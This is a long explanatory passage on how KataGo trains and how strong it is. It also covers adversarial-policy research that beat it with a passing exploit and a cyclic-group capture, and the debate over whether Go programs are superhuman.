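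Global pooling carries information across the whole board, whereas each ordinary layer passes it along by only one line. KataGo's 20-block network has enough layers to cover the board, but its 6-block network reaches only 14 lines, about as far as AlphaGo's policy network. At two or three places in the network, KataGo also takes the average and maximum of certain channels over the entire board and feeds the results back to every point. If a channel marked places where a player can make a threat during a ko, for example, the maximum would indicate at every point whether such a threat exists anywhere. Wu suggests that pooling also helps with style of play, since strong players prefer simple moves when they are ahead and complications when they are behind, and who is ahead depends on the whole board.

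KataGo's largest measured gain in training efficiency came from giving the network more to predict. Suppose the network evaluates a position as if a white group were alive, but the group dies and White loses the game. In AlphaGo Zero, the only feedback to the value output is that White lost, so the network needs many games to learn which part of the board was responsible. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. Here that prediction is wrong only at the dead group's points, so those points provide the correction. Another output predicts the final score. Wu's general rule is that when a result is made up of smaller events, it helps to predict those events too. For a similar reason, KataGo also predicts the opponent's next move, although it never uses that prediction in play.

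KataGo has to finish its training games instead of resigning, so that it gets correct ownership data. Once one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo saves time by searching less and storing fewer positions.

The last group of savings comes from Go-specific input features, which AlphaGo Zero did without. Ordinary code computes which groups have one, two or three liberties, which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, and which areas are pass-alive, and KataGo's network receives the results as input. The network therefore doesn't have to discover ladders slowly, as AlphaGo Zero had to.

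Wu measured the effect of each technique by repeating the first two days of training without it. The last column gives the training time needed to reach a given strength without that technique, relative to the full program.

| Technique removed | Elo after about two days | Training time for equal strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
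| Playout cap randomisation | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Hand-made inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Ownership and score prediction | 1139 | 1.65 |

The factors multiply to 9.1, well short of the fiftyfold saving over ELF. Wu thinks the true product is larger, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the techniques' benefits don't overlap, which Wu lacked the resources to test. Some evidence suggests the techniques also work outside KataGo. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that adding either playout cap randomisation or forced playouts with pruning made a different AlphaZero-style program learn faster.

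KataGo differs from its predecessors in two further ways that matter more to users than to training speed. Besides winning, it tries to some extent to win by more. For a final margin of x points it adds

0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/19)

to the value of the result, where a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, x₀ is the margin it currently expects, and π here is the ordinary number 3.14. Five extra points are worth 0.066, about as much as raising the chance of winning by 3.3 percentage points. A hundred extra points are worth only 0.35, so the program has little reason to gamble on a huge margin. This gives KataGo a reason not to throw away points in a won game, as Crazy Stone did against Yoda.

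KataGo's training games are also unusually varied. It plays on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, under different rules on suicide and repetition, with varying komi and sometimes handicap stones. In 5% of games it plays an odd move early and adjusts the komi to make the game fair again, and in 2.5% of positions it branches off to study the answer to a move it would not normally choose. Wu wanted the program to cope with the mistakes in human games, so that amateurs could use it to analyse their own play. The same network still plays both sides in all of these games.

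### From 513 to 15,000 GPU-days

Wu released KataGo's code and networks. A later, longer private run took 6,730 V100 GPU-days and ended in June 2020. Since then, volunteers have continued training from its final network in a public distributed run. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest fully rated network of 2022, with 40 blocks of 256 channels, took at least 15,881 GPU-days and 56.6 million games to train. They obtained this minimum by assuming that each new training position took at least as much computation as the average one in the private run. This is likely because the public run used larger networks and raised the two search limits to 1,500 and 250 visits.

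Trained with thirty times as much compute, KataGo's 2022 network at 512 visits per move is an estimated 940 Elo points stronger than its 2019 network at 1,600.

In 2026 KataGo has been moving from convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, to transformers, in which every point can exchange information directly with every other. Its latest convolutional networks use "nested bottleneck" blocks, which reduce the data to fewer channels for most of the processing. The project added one with 28 blocks and 512 channels to its training site in March for general use. In April it added a larger one, with 40 blocks and 768 channels, and began using it for self-play. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version to support transformers. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and planned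 to switch the main training run to them once enough volunteers had installed the new version.

### How strong is the network without a search?

A program can play without search by choosing the move its network gives the highest probability. AlphaGo Zero was rated 3055 without search and 5185 with five seconds of search per move. The lower rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, which had needed a full search to beat Fan Hui. With a gap of that size, the weaker player would be expected to win about 37% of games.

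AlphaGo's policy network, playing without search in 2015, was rated 1517. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero's network was about 1,540 points stronger without search, while the complete program had improved by 2,040 points from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero. Most of the improvement therefore came from the stronger network. Search still added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero, more than it had ever added to AlphaGo. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody could check that figure directly, because it rests on a chain of matches between opponents of intermediate strength.

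Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of KataGo's 2022 network without search in two ways. On KGS, copies of a slightly earlier network that played without searching ranked among leading European amateurs and professionals, at about the level of a top-100 European player. This comparison may overstate the network's strength, because people play less carefully online than in tournaments, or understate it, because they can play a fixed program repeatedly until they learn how to beat it. The second estimate links KataGo to the world rankings through ELF's 20 wins against professionals and a series of matches between programs. It gives a rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional, when the top human player had 3845. Elsewhere they call the network "competitive with top professionals", a stronger claim than either estimate supports.

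The same method shows how quickly a little search raises the level:

| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 3063 | among the top 500 |
| 512 | 4500 | 655 points above the top player |

Between 8 and 512 visits, each doubling adds about 240 rating points. Wang and colleagues put the start of superhuman play at around 128 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 64 for a stronger network from December 2023. Both thresholds depend on ratings from games between programs carrying over to games against people, so they are better treated as orders of magnitude than as exact limits.

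Sixty-four visits aren't enough to try each of the roughly 250 legal moves once. Searching every sequence of four moves would take 250^4, or about 3.9 billion positions, which is 61 million times as many. Even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search to the same depth would need about 125,000 positions, nearly 2,000 times as many as KataGo's 64. KataGo can manage with so few because its network, like AlphaGo's, limits the search to a handful of plausible moves.

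The drawback is that the search seldom checks moves to which the network gives a very low probability. Under the settings in Wu's paper, KataGo initially values an untried move at up to 0.2 below the position it comes from, then adds the usual bonus. For a move with a probability of one in a thousand, the bonus after 64 visits is 0.009. KataGo will therefore choose its play without searching that move, unless the moves it has tried turn out much worse than expected.

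## Looking for weaknesses: best-response training and the passing attack, 2020 to 2022

Before anyone trained an opponent specifically to beat a superhuman Go program, programmers already knew that such programs misjudged some positions, most clearly ladders. For *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 100 ladder situations and tested their program on them throughout its training. Its ladder play improved, got worse when they reduced the size of the training steps, and then recovered, but the program still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. An earlier version had won all 20 of its games against professionals despite this weakness. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes fell suddenly during those games, but the professionals could never keep the advantage.

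Tian and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (2019) suspect that the network memorises particular ladders instead of learning a rule that covers all of them. They explain that search doesn't fully make up for this because a visit is unlikely to pick every correct move in a long sequence, even if each has a high probability. At 95% per move, a visit would follow a 63-move ladder to its end only about 4% of the time. Later networks had similar trouble. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested trained networks on ladders from human games and reports results in line with those for ELF.

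Wang and colleagues list other known weaknesses, drawing on discussions with David Wu. Programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured, and they misplayed a few extremely complicated openings. KataGo addressed the first problem by including ladder results and liberty counts in its network's input, and the second by training on a large collection of opening variations. Such fixes are possible only once someone knows about the weakness.

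Michael Dennis, a member of Wang's group, prompted the project by building a position by hand that KataGo played badly. In the published position, Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by connecting them all, which traps a large white group. Black can do this with a simple method, connecting two columns whenever White plays between them and otherwise connecting any pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. But such a position would hardly arise in a real game, so the group still had to find out whether an opponent making ordinary moves could lead KataGo into a comparable mistake.

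### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to a player is the strategy that does best against that player. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, an opponent might play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average, rock breaks even, and scissors loses 0.25, so the best response is to play paper every time.

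Perfect play in this game means choosing each of the three with equal probability, which guarantees an average of 0 against anyone. A strategy's exploitability is the amount that the best response to it gains beyond the result of perfect play. It is 0.25 for the player who favours rock, 1 for someone who always plays rock, and 0 for someone who mixes evenly. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs.

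Ordinary matches can miss this kind of weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock breaks even on average against one who mixes evenly, however many rounds they play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. One program lost an average of 0.72 units per game to an opponent whose training method approaches perfect play, but about 2.2 units per game, averaged over the two seats, to an opponent trained only to beat it.

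Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for a form of poker with 10^14 decision points and impossible for Go. But any trained opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response must do at least as well.

In games that end in a win or a loss, exploitability alone is also a poor measure of strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning strategy.

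There were good reasons to expect that such an opponent would be hard to train against a self-play program. In self-play, a program's opponent benefits from its mistakes, so training should reward moves that exploit any weakness in the current version, and later versions should learn to defend against them. A mathematical result supports this reasoning. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average play so far. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium.

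The guarantee requires an exact best response at every step and an average over the whole history. Without the averaging, play can cycle. A player who responds only to the opponent's latest choice in rock-paper-scissors moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without learning to mix them. *ApproxED* (2023) notes that methods for finding equilibria commonly cycle or diverge. Go programs meet neither condition. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on its latest 500,000 games, and each update changed its network slightly instead of computing a best response.

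Many researchers still thought that strong Go programs would be hard to exploit. Czarnecki and others had argued in 2020 that cycles like rock-paper-scissors become rarer in real games as the players get stronger. If so, a program that beats professionals should rarely lose to an opponent that beginners can beat.

### Earlier attacks

In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that self-play could leave serious weaknesses in simulated robots. They trained opponents against robots that had learned by self-play, and these opponents often won by causing small changes in the robots' movements. But the robots were far less capable than people, so they may have lost simply because they lacked skill.

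Timbers and colleagues applied the same idea to Go. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player can treat it as part of the environment and faces an ordinary learning problem. Timbers and colleagues trained a new program with AlphaZero's method and let its search use the fixed opponent's move probabilities. According to Wang and colleagues, the new program won 90% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

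That replica's strength is uncertain because it never played people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated it by linking the replica to other programs, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly better than Lee Sedol. The replica was also private, so outsiders couldn't test it.

Lan and colleagues (2022) instead altered the input to KataGo's network. By adding two moves to the record of the game, they could make KataGo play badly at up to 50 visits per move, even though a search of 800 visits showed that the added moves hardly affected the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues object that in the altered record KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move, which is far from anything in the network's training. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

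### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues allowed their adversary only what any player may do: place a stone or pass. The victim was a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could give the victim's network any position and read its outputs, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but had no access to the weights. The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary's network started with random weights. It had 6 blocks and 96 channels, against 40 blocks and 256 channels for the strongest victim, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position.
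2. The adversary played games against the victim instead of itself. Training used only the positions in which the adversary was to move, because its purpose was to beat the victim and not to imitate it.
3. The adversary searched 600 visits per move. On its own turns in the tree, it chose moves by the usual formula. On the victim's turns, it drew a move at random from the probabilities given by the victim's network.
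4. When the adversary won more than half its games, a stronger victim took over. The first series went through six KataGo networks, all playing without search.

The third step makes traps attractive. Suppose a move loses if the opponent finds the right reply and wins otherwise, and the victim's network gives that reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search would eventually concentrate on the right reply and value the move near −1. The adversary's search weights each reply by the victim's probability of playing it, so it values the move at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

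The prediction is accurate only for a victim that plays without search. A searching victim finds more of the right replies, so the adversary overestimates how well its traps will work. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that runs the victim's own search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This version predicts the victim's moves much better, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses.

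The difficulty had to increase gradually because a random network would lose almost every game against the strongest KataGo, and a program that only loses learns little from the results. KataGo's extra outputs, such as the prediction of who will own each point, also helped the adversary learn from lost games.

Training could have produced an adversary that was simply better at Go, and its wins would not have been evidence of weaknesses peculiar to KataGo. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tracked how much compute the training used and tested the adversary against people. A member of the group who was a novice at Go beat the first adversary overwhelmingly. The results therefore form a circle, in which the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo without search, and KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional, would beat the novice.

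### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 V100 GPU-days, which is 0.13% of the minimum estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

In one published game, the adversary played Black and took the bottom right corner. KataGo, as White, controlled most of the rest of the board, but some of the adversary's stones were scattered through that area. A human player would consider those stones dead and White far ahead. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. Under the rules in use, the adversary got points for its corner, but KataGo got none for the empty points around the scattered stones, so the adversary won.

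The same thing can happen on a 7×7 board. In this simplified example, X is the adversary, O is KataGo, komi is 6.5, and it is White's turn.

```
7   . . . O X . .
6   . . . O X . .
5   . O . O X X X
4   . X . O X . .
3   . O . O X . .
2   . . . O X . .
1   . . . O X . .
    a b c d e f g
```

The black stone at b4 can't escape. If White captures it, White gets all 28 points on the left, plus komi, and wins 34.5 to 21. But if White passes and Black passes too, the 18 empty points on the left count for neither player, because they connect to stones of both colours. White then scores 15.5 from nine stones and komi. Black scores 21 on the right and one for b4, and wins by 6.5.

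The softened scoring rule for dead stones makes no difference here, because White's wall is not pass-alive. If White kept passing, Black could fill the left side and capture the wall.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in detail. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move of each game, its network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, close to the actual 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo's network misjudged the positions because they were so unlike those in its self-play games.

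The passing attack sometimes worked without any training. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random and passed when passing would win. Against the strongest network, the best simple attack, which played random moves as close to the edge as possible, won 45% of its games as White and almost none as Black. Most of its wins came from komi. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

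### Did KataGo really lose?

Go players objected at once that KataGo had won these games by any normal standard, since human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and give KataGo the territory. They argued that KataGo passed because it had nothing left to gain, and that the adversary won only because of a quirk in computer scoring.

Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under these rules and was configured to use them. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and this rule set was at least as common in training as any other. Wu estimated that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or up to 20% counting variants whose differences don't matter here. KataGo also has an option to pass earlier to suit human opponents, but the group had switched it off.

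The debate continued in a LessWrong thread with the same title as the group's first paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Several critics at first assumed that KataGo had trained under rules that would have given it the win. One of them withdrew the claim after checking the definition of pass-alive. Another commenter pointed out that KataGo stopped making the losing pass when it searched more under the same rules. If passing had been correct under those rules, more search would not have changed its choice.

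The reply shows that the network made a mistake, but not how much the mistake matters. A commenter in the same thread argued that the network is supposed to suggest moves for the search to check, so its errors are harmless if a short search corrects them. To correct the error in the 7×7 example, KataGo only has to look at what happens if both players pass.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. Further evidence on search weakened this claim considerably. According to the LessWrong thread, Wu confirmed that without search, the network would pass in the published positions, but found that even a tiny search stopped it. The group later repeated its tests with settings closer to those of normal matches, and the adversary won only 15% of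 games against KataGo with 8 visits per move. A version that ran KataGo's search inside its own won 88% at 8 visits and 8% at 16. Neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, and 32 is still below the estimated threshold for superhuman play.

The passing attack therefore exposed a real error in a strong network, but it did not show that a superhuman program could lose to a weak opponent. Some specialists were unimpressed for another reason. One critic wrote on Twitter that the exploitability of simple self-play was textbook knowledge in multi-agent research. The group replied that most machine learning experts they had consulted beforehand had expected the attack to fail.

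### The patch

Wang and colleagues stopped the passing attack by changing KataGo's code, without retraining its network. The patched program can pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. It also cannot play inside that territory, because it might otherwise fill its own eyes before it was allowed to pass. In the 7×7 example, White would have to keep playing and could capture b4.

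The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch had only a small effect on normal play. Against the original KataGo, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move.

The patch created a new weakness in seki, where a player often needs to pass because filling a shared liberty would be fatal. In one position that Wang and colleagues published, Black is winning and has no useful move left. The original KataGo, with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version isn't allowed to pass, so it fills one of the shared liberties, loses its stones in the corner and loses the game by 25.5 points. The group discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. That adversary consistently set up similar seki positions but lost to the original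 program.

The patch was also inconvenient for human opponents, since KataGo would keep playing long after the result was clear. The researchers used it mainly to remove passing as a way to win. They then trained a new adversary from random weights against the patched program, and it learned to win by capturing a large group.

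## The cyclic attack, 2022 to 2023

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the patched KataGo wins by using a few of its stones as bait. KataGo surrounds the bait with a closed ring of stones, called a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A simple move would often save the group, but KataGo's network evaluates the group as safe, so the program plays elsewhere.

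The next diagram shows a simplified example from the middle of an imaginary larger board. X is KataGo and O is the adversary. The outer white stones connect to safe white stones beyond the diagram, and the black stone at h5 belongs to a safe black group on the right.

```
9   O O O O O O O .
8   O X X X X X O .
7   O X O O . X O .
6   O X O . O X O .
5   O X O O O X . X
4   O X O . O X O .
3   O X . O O X O .
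2   O X X X X X O .
1   O O O O O O O .
    a b c d e f g h
```

KataGo's ring has 20 stones and three liberties, at c3, e7 and g5. The white group inside is alive because it has eyes at d4 and d6, so KataGo can't save the ring by capturing that group. KataGo can still save it by playing g5, which connects the ring to h5. If KataGo plays elsewhere and White takes g5, the ring is dead. The two remaining liberties can't become eyes, since a white stone on either of them connects to the living group. White can then capture all 20 stones in two more moves.

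In real games the ring is looser and has more liberties, so KataGo gets many more chances to save it.

### One game in stages

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur who worked on the project, went through a typical game for *Game analysis*, a page on the group's website. KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits per move, while the adversary used 600.

1. The adversary played poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90%, and a strong human player in its place would also have had a large advantage.
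2. From move 20 the adversary built a small, square group in one quarter of the board, which a player would normally judge dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helped later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.
3. At move 74 the adversary began to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it gradually surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which had linked up into a ring.
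4. At move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even somebody who had played for only a few months might have found a way to do it. KataGo played a different move, and after that the ring couldn't escape.
5. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

The bait in this game didn't have two eyes, unlike the white group in the diagram. Stones without two eyes are dead only as long as the stones around them are safe. Once the adversary had closed off the ring from outside, the ring didn't have enough eyes or liberties of its own to survive.

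In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth before it collapses. In a second game on the same page, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits per move, and the two sides were fighting a ko.

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
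| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring on move 273 and won by 140.5 points. The adversary's estimate changed much more gradually than KataGo's, so the swings in KataGo's estimate probably came from its search finding the danger on some turns and missing it on others.

### How the adversary arrived at rings

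The adversary's training began against a small, early KataGo network without search and ended against the strongest network with 131,072 visits per move. Pelrine looked at sample games from the whole run. At first the adversary beat only the early network, and he couldn't find a consistent strategy in its games.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat KataGo's strongest network playing without search, using a different trick. It lured KataGo into forming one large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary captured everything on the next move. The group was only sometimes a ring. The trick almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, because a short search was enough to find the capture.

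From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that after mastering KataGo without search, the adversary needed about 300 million more steps to reliably beat KataGo with 4,096 visits. Its early rings still gave KataGo a chance to escape until just before the capture. Later it learned to set traps where KataGo's last chance came at least three moves earlier.

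As the adversary got better at beating the strongest network, it got worse at beating the early one. The early network is weak and, like a human beginner, makes many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save the group under attack. The strongest network takes points elsewhere instead.

### Win rates and cost

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

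| KataGo's visits per move | Patched against passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did at least as well against the original KataGo as against the patched one, so its wins don't depend on the patch. The last two rows are less precise. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. The group also ran that search on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than a slower search with the same number of visits. Even so, ten million visits is far more than anyone uses in practice, and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

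The games are rarely close, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on the website's *Cyclic attack* page, it won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. It forms rings and wins only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

Training took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the minimum estimate for KataGo. That is about a hundred times the cost of the passing attack and more than four times what Wu spent on the first published KataGo. A cheaper version was nearly as good at 4,096 visits:

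| Training (V100 GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The adversary played about a million training games, under 2% as many as KataGo. Its games took more compute on average than KataGo's because KataGo searched so heavily towards the end of the adversary's training.

### Why more search helps but is not a cure

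More search corrects the network's error only if it reaches positions where the ring has been captured, so the number of visits KataGo needs depends on how many moves away the capture is. If one visit in five follows the critical line at each move, a capture six moves away gets one visit in 15,625 (5^6). A capture eight moves away gets one in 390,625 (5^8), so the search needs 25 times as many visits to reach it.

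Pelrine measured how much extra search helps KataGo, using ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each game, he went back to the last position that KataGo could still have won and let it search for longer.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

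These games were against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. Further training against deeper searches taught it to set traps that took more moves to play out. In 25 of the earlier version's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 of the final version's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, and the positions were more complicated.

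Pelrine then took five games that KataGo, using a million visits per move, had lost to the final version, and gave KataGo a billion visits at its last chance to win. It chose a losing move in all five. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes KataGo more robust, but that no realistic amount of search would remove the weakness.

Some of KataGo's wins at high visit counts also came from the adversary's mistakes. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the network alone, without search, so it may leave a ring on the board because it doesn't expect KataGo to defend. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but had a winning position at some point in five of them. When Wang and colleagues let the adversary run KataGo's search inside its own, it found the right move in all five positions. In one position it needed to simulate only 10 visits for each KataGo move,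 and in another it needed 100,000. An adversary with better predictions would probably win more than 82% of its games at a million visits.

### How well the adversary plays Go

The adversary is a weak player against people. Tony Wang, one of the project's leaders and a novice at Go, beat the final version twice, by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White, according to *Human games*. The group also ran the adversary on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public there and ranked at about 17 kyu. Amateur grades count down from roughly 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, so 17 kyu is a novice's level. The strongest KataGo bot available to play on KGS around that time was ranked 9 dan, about 25 grades higher.

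In these games the adversary was at a disadvantage because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have made much difference, since the attack works poorly even against some other KataGo networks.

Against KataGo with 4,096 search visits, the adversary does best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. Going beyond 600 doesn't help and may hurt. This suggests that the adversary doesn't win by calculating better than KataGo, because it should then gain from extra search, as KataGo does in ordinary games.

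### Other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without retraining, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. In these games the adversary still predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong essay from February 2023, Tony Wang explained why such low win rates matter. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated among the 250 best players, yet this adversary loses to Wang. He added that the adversary's wins against the two programs all came from capturing rings.

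In the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player who had watched these games suggested that the adversary didn't win more of them because it had memorised sequences that lead KataGo into forming a ring, and other programs don't always follow them. David Wu's tests fit this explanation. He set up positions with rings and evaluated them with Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another program built on AlphaZero's method. All three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. So the programs share the weakness, but an adversary trained on one of them has trouble steering the others into it.

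### Winning by hand

People can adapt the plan to each opponent. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself, without computer help during play.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | even games | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | bot received 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | won at each handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | won 6 of 9 |
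| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | won the published game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | won the published game |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and nobody in Wang's group helped run it. In the one even game that Pelrine lost to it, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With nine extra stones at the start, a top professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

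The game against KataGo with 100,000 visits followed the usual pattern. Pelrine had the bait in place by move 36, and by move 95 he had made completing the ring KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had many gaps, and the bot could easily have made a living group or captured some of the surrounding stones, but it did neither.

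The LessWrong essay turns the method into a recipe:

1. Make a small group with barely enough room to live inside the program's territory, or start from dead stones there.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn. The outer stones don't need eyes, but they must keep the ring from reaching the rest of the board.
3. Start filling the ring's liberties, even if a count suggests that you will lose the race.
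4. Ignore the program's moves elsewhere unless they demand an answer.

According to the essay, most readers probably couldn't carry out the attack. The attacker has to keep the outer stones connected, judge which threats are real and hold enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to a news item republished by the American Go Association. His wins show only that a strong amateur can learn the attack.

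Other players have repeated the attack. Gleave and colleagues point to games in which people beat Sai and FineArt, two other strong programs. Tony Wang mentioned a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili who seemed to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them nine stones. A video by the same player shows FineArt and Golaxy, another Chinese program, misjudging rings in test positions. For Golaxy, Wang cited only these positions, which are weaker evidence than a win in a full game.

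### The dispute over "superhuman"

The Financial Times reported Pelrine's wins in February 2023, and critics asked whether anyone should still call these programs superhuman. In *David beats Go-liath*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took the wins as a reminder that a program trained on enormous amounts of data may still fail in unfamiliar situations. He also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked on the attack, as saying people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

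The LessWrong essay makes the more detailed case against the word. KataGo loses to strong amateurs who know what to do, and the essay's author argued in the comments that it shouldn't matter where they learned it. Chess players routinely prepare with computers, and if somebody beat Magnus Carlsen with a computer's refutation of one of his favourite openings, the win would still be that player's. Pelrine learned a general plan rather than a list of moves, and he applied it to positions that neither he nor the adversary had seen before, which is much of what skill at Go consists of. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit like this. KataGo misjudges whether a group is alive, which is one of the first things a beginner learns to judge.

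A commenter on the essay replied that people deserve only part of the credit, since a KataGo-style program found the strategy using a significant share of KataGo's own training compute. If somebody played millions of games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen and memorised the result, it would be doubtful who had really beaten him. No human champion has faced an opponent with that advantage. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before the adversary did. The weakness also rarely matters in ordinary play, where Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. KataGo remains as far ahead of the best professionals as it was before, provided they don't know the trick.

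The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what "superhuman" should mean. Despite Pelrine's wins, KataGo is superhuman if the word means stronger than the best professionals in ordinary even games, but not if it means that no person can beat the program. Elo ratings can't settle the question because they place every player on a single scale, and no such scale can show that the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice.

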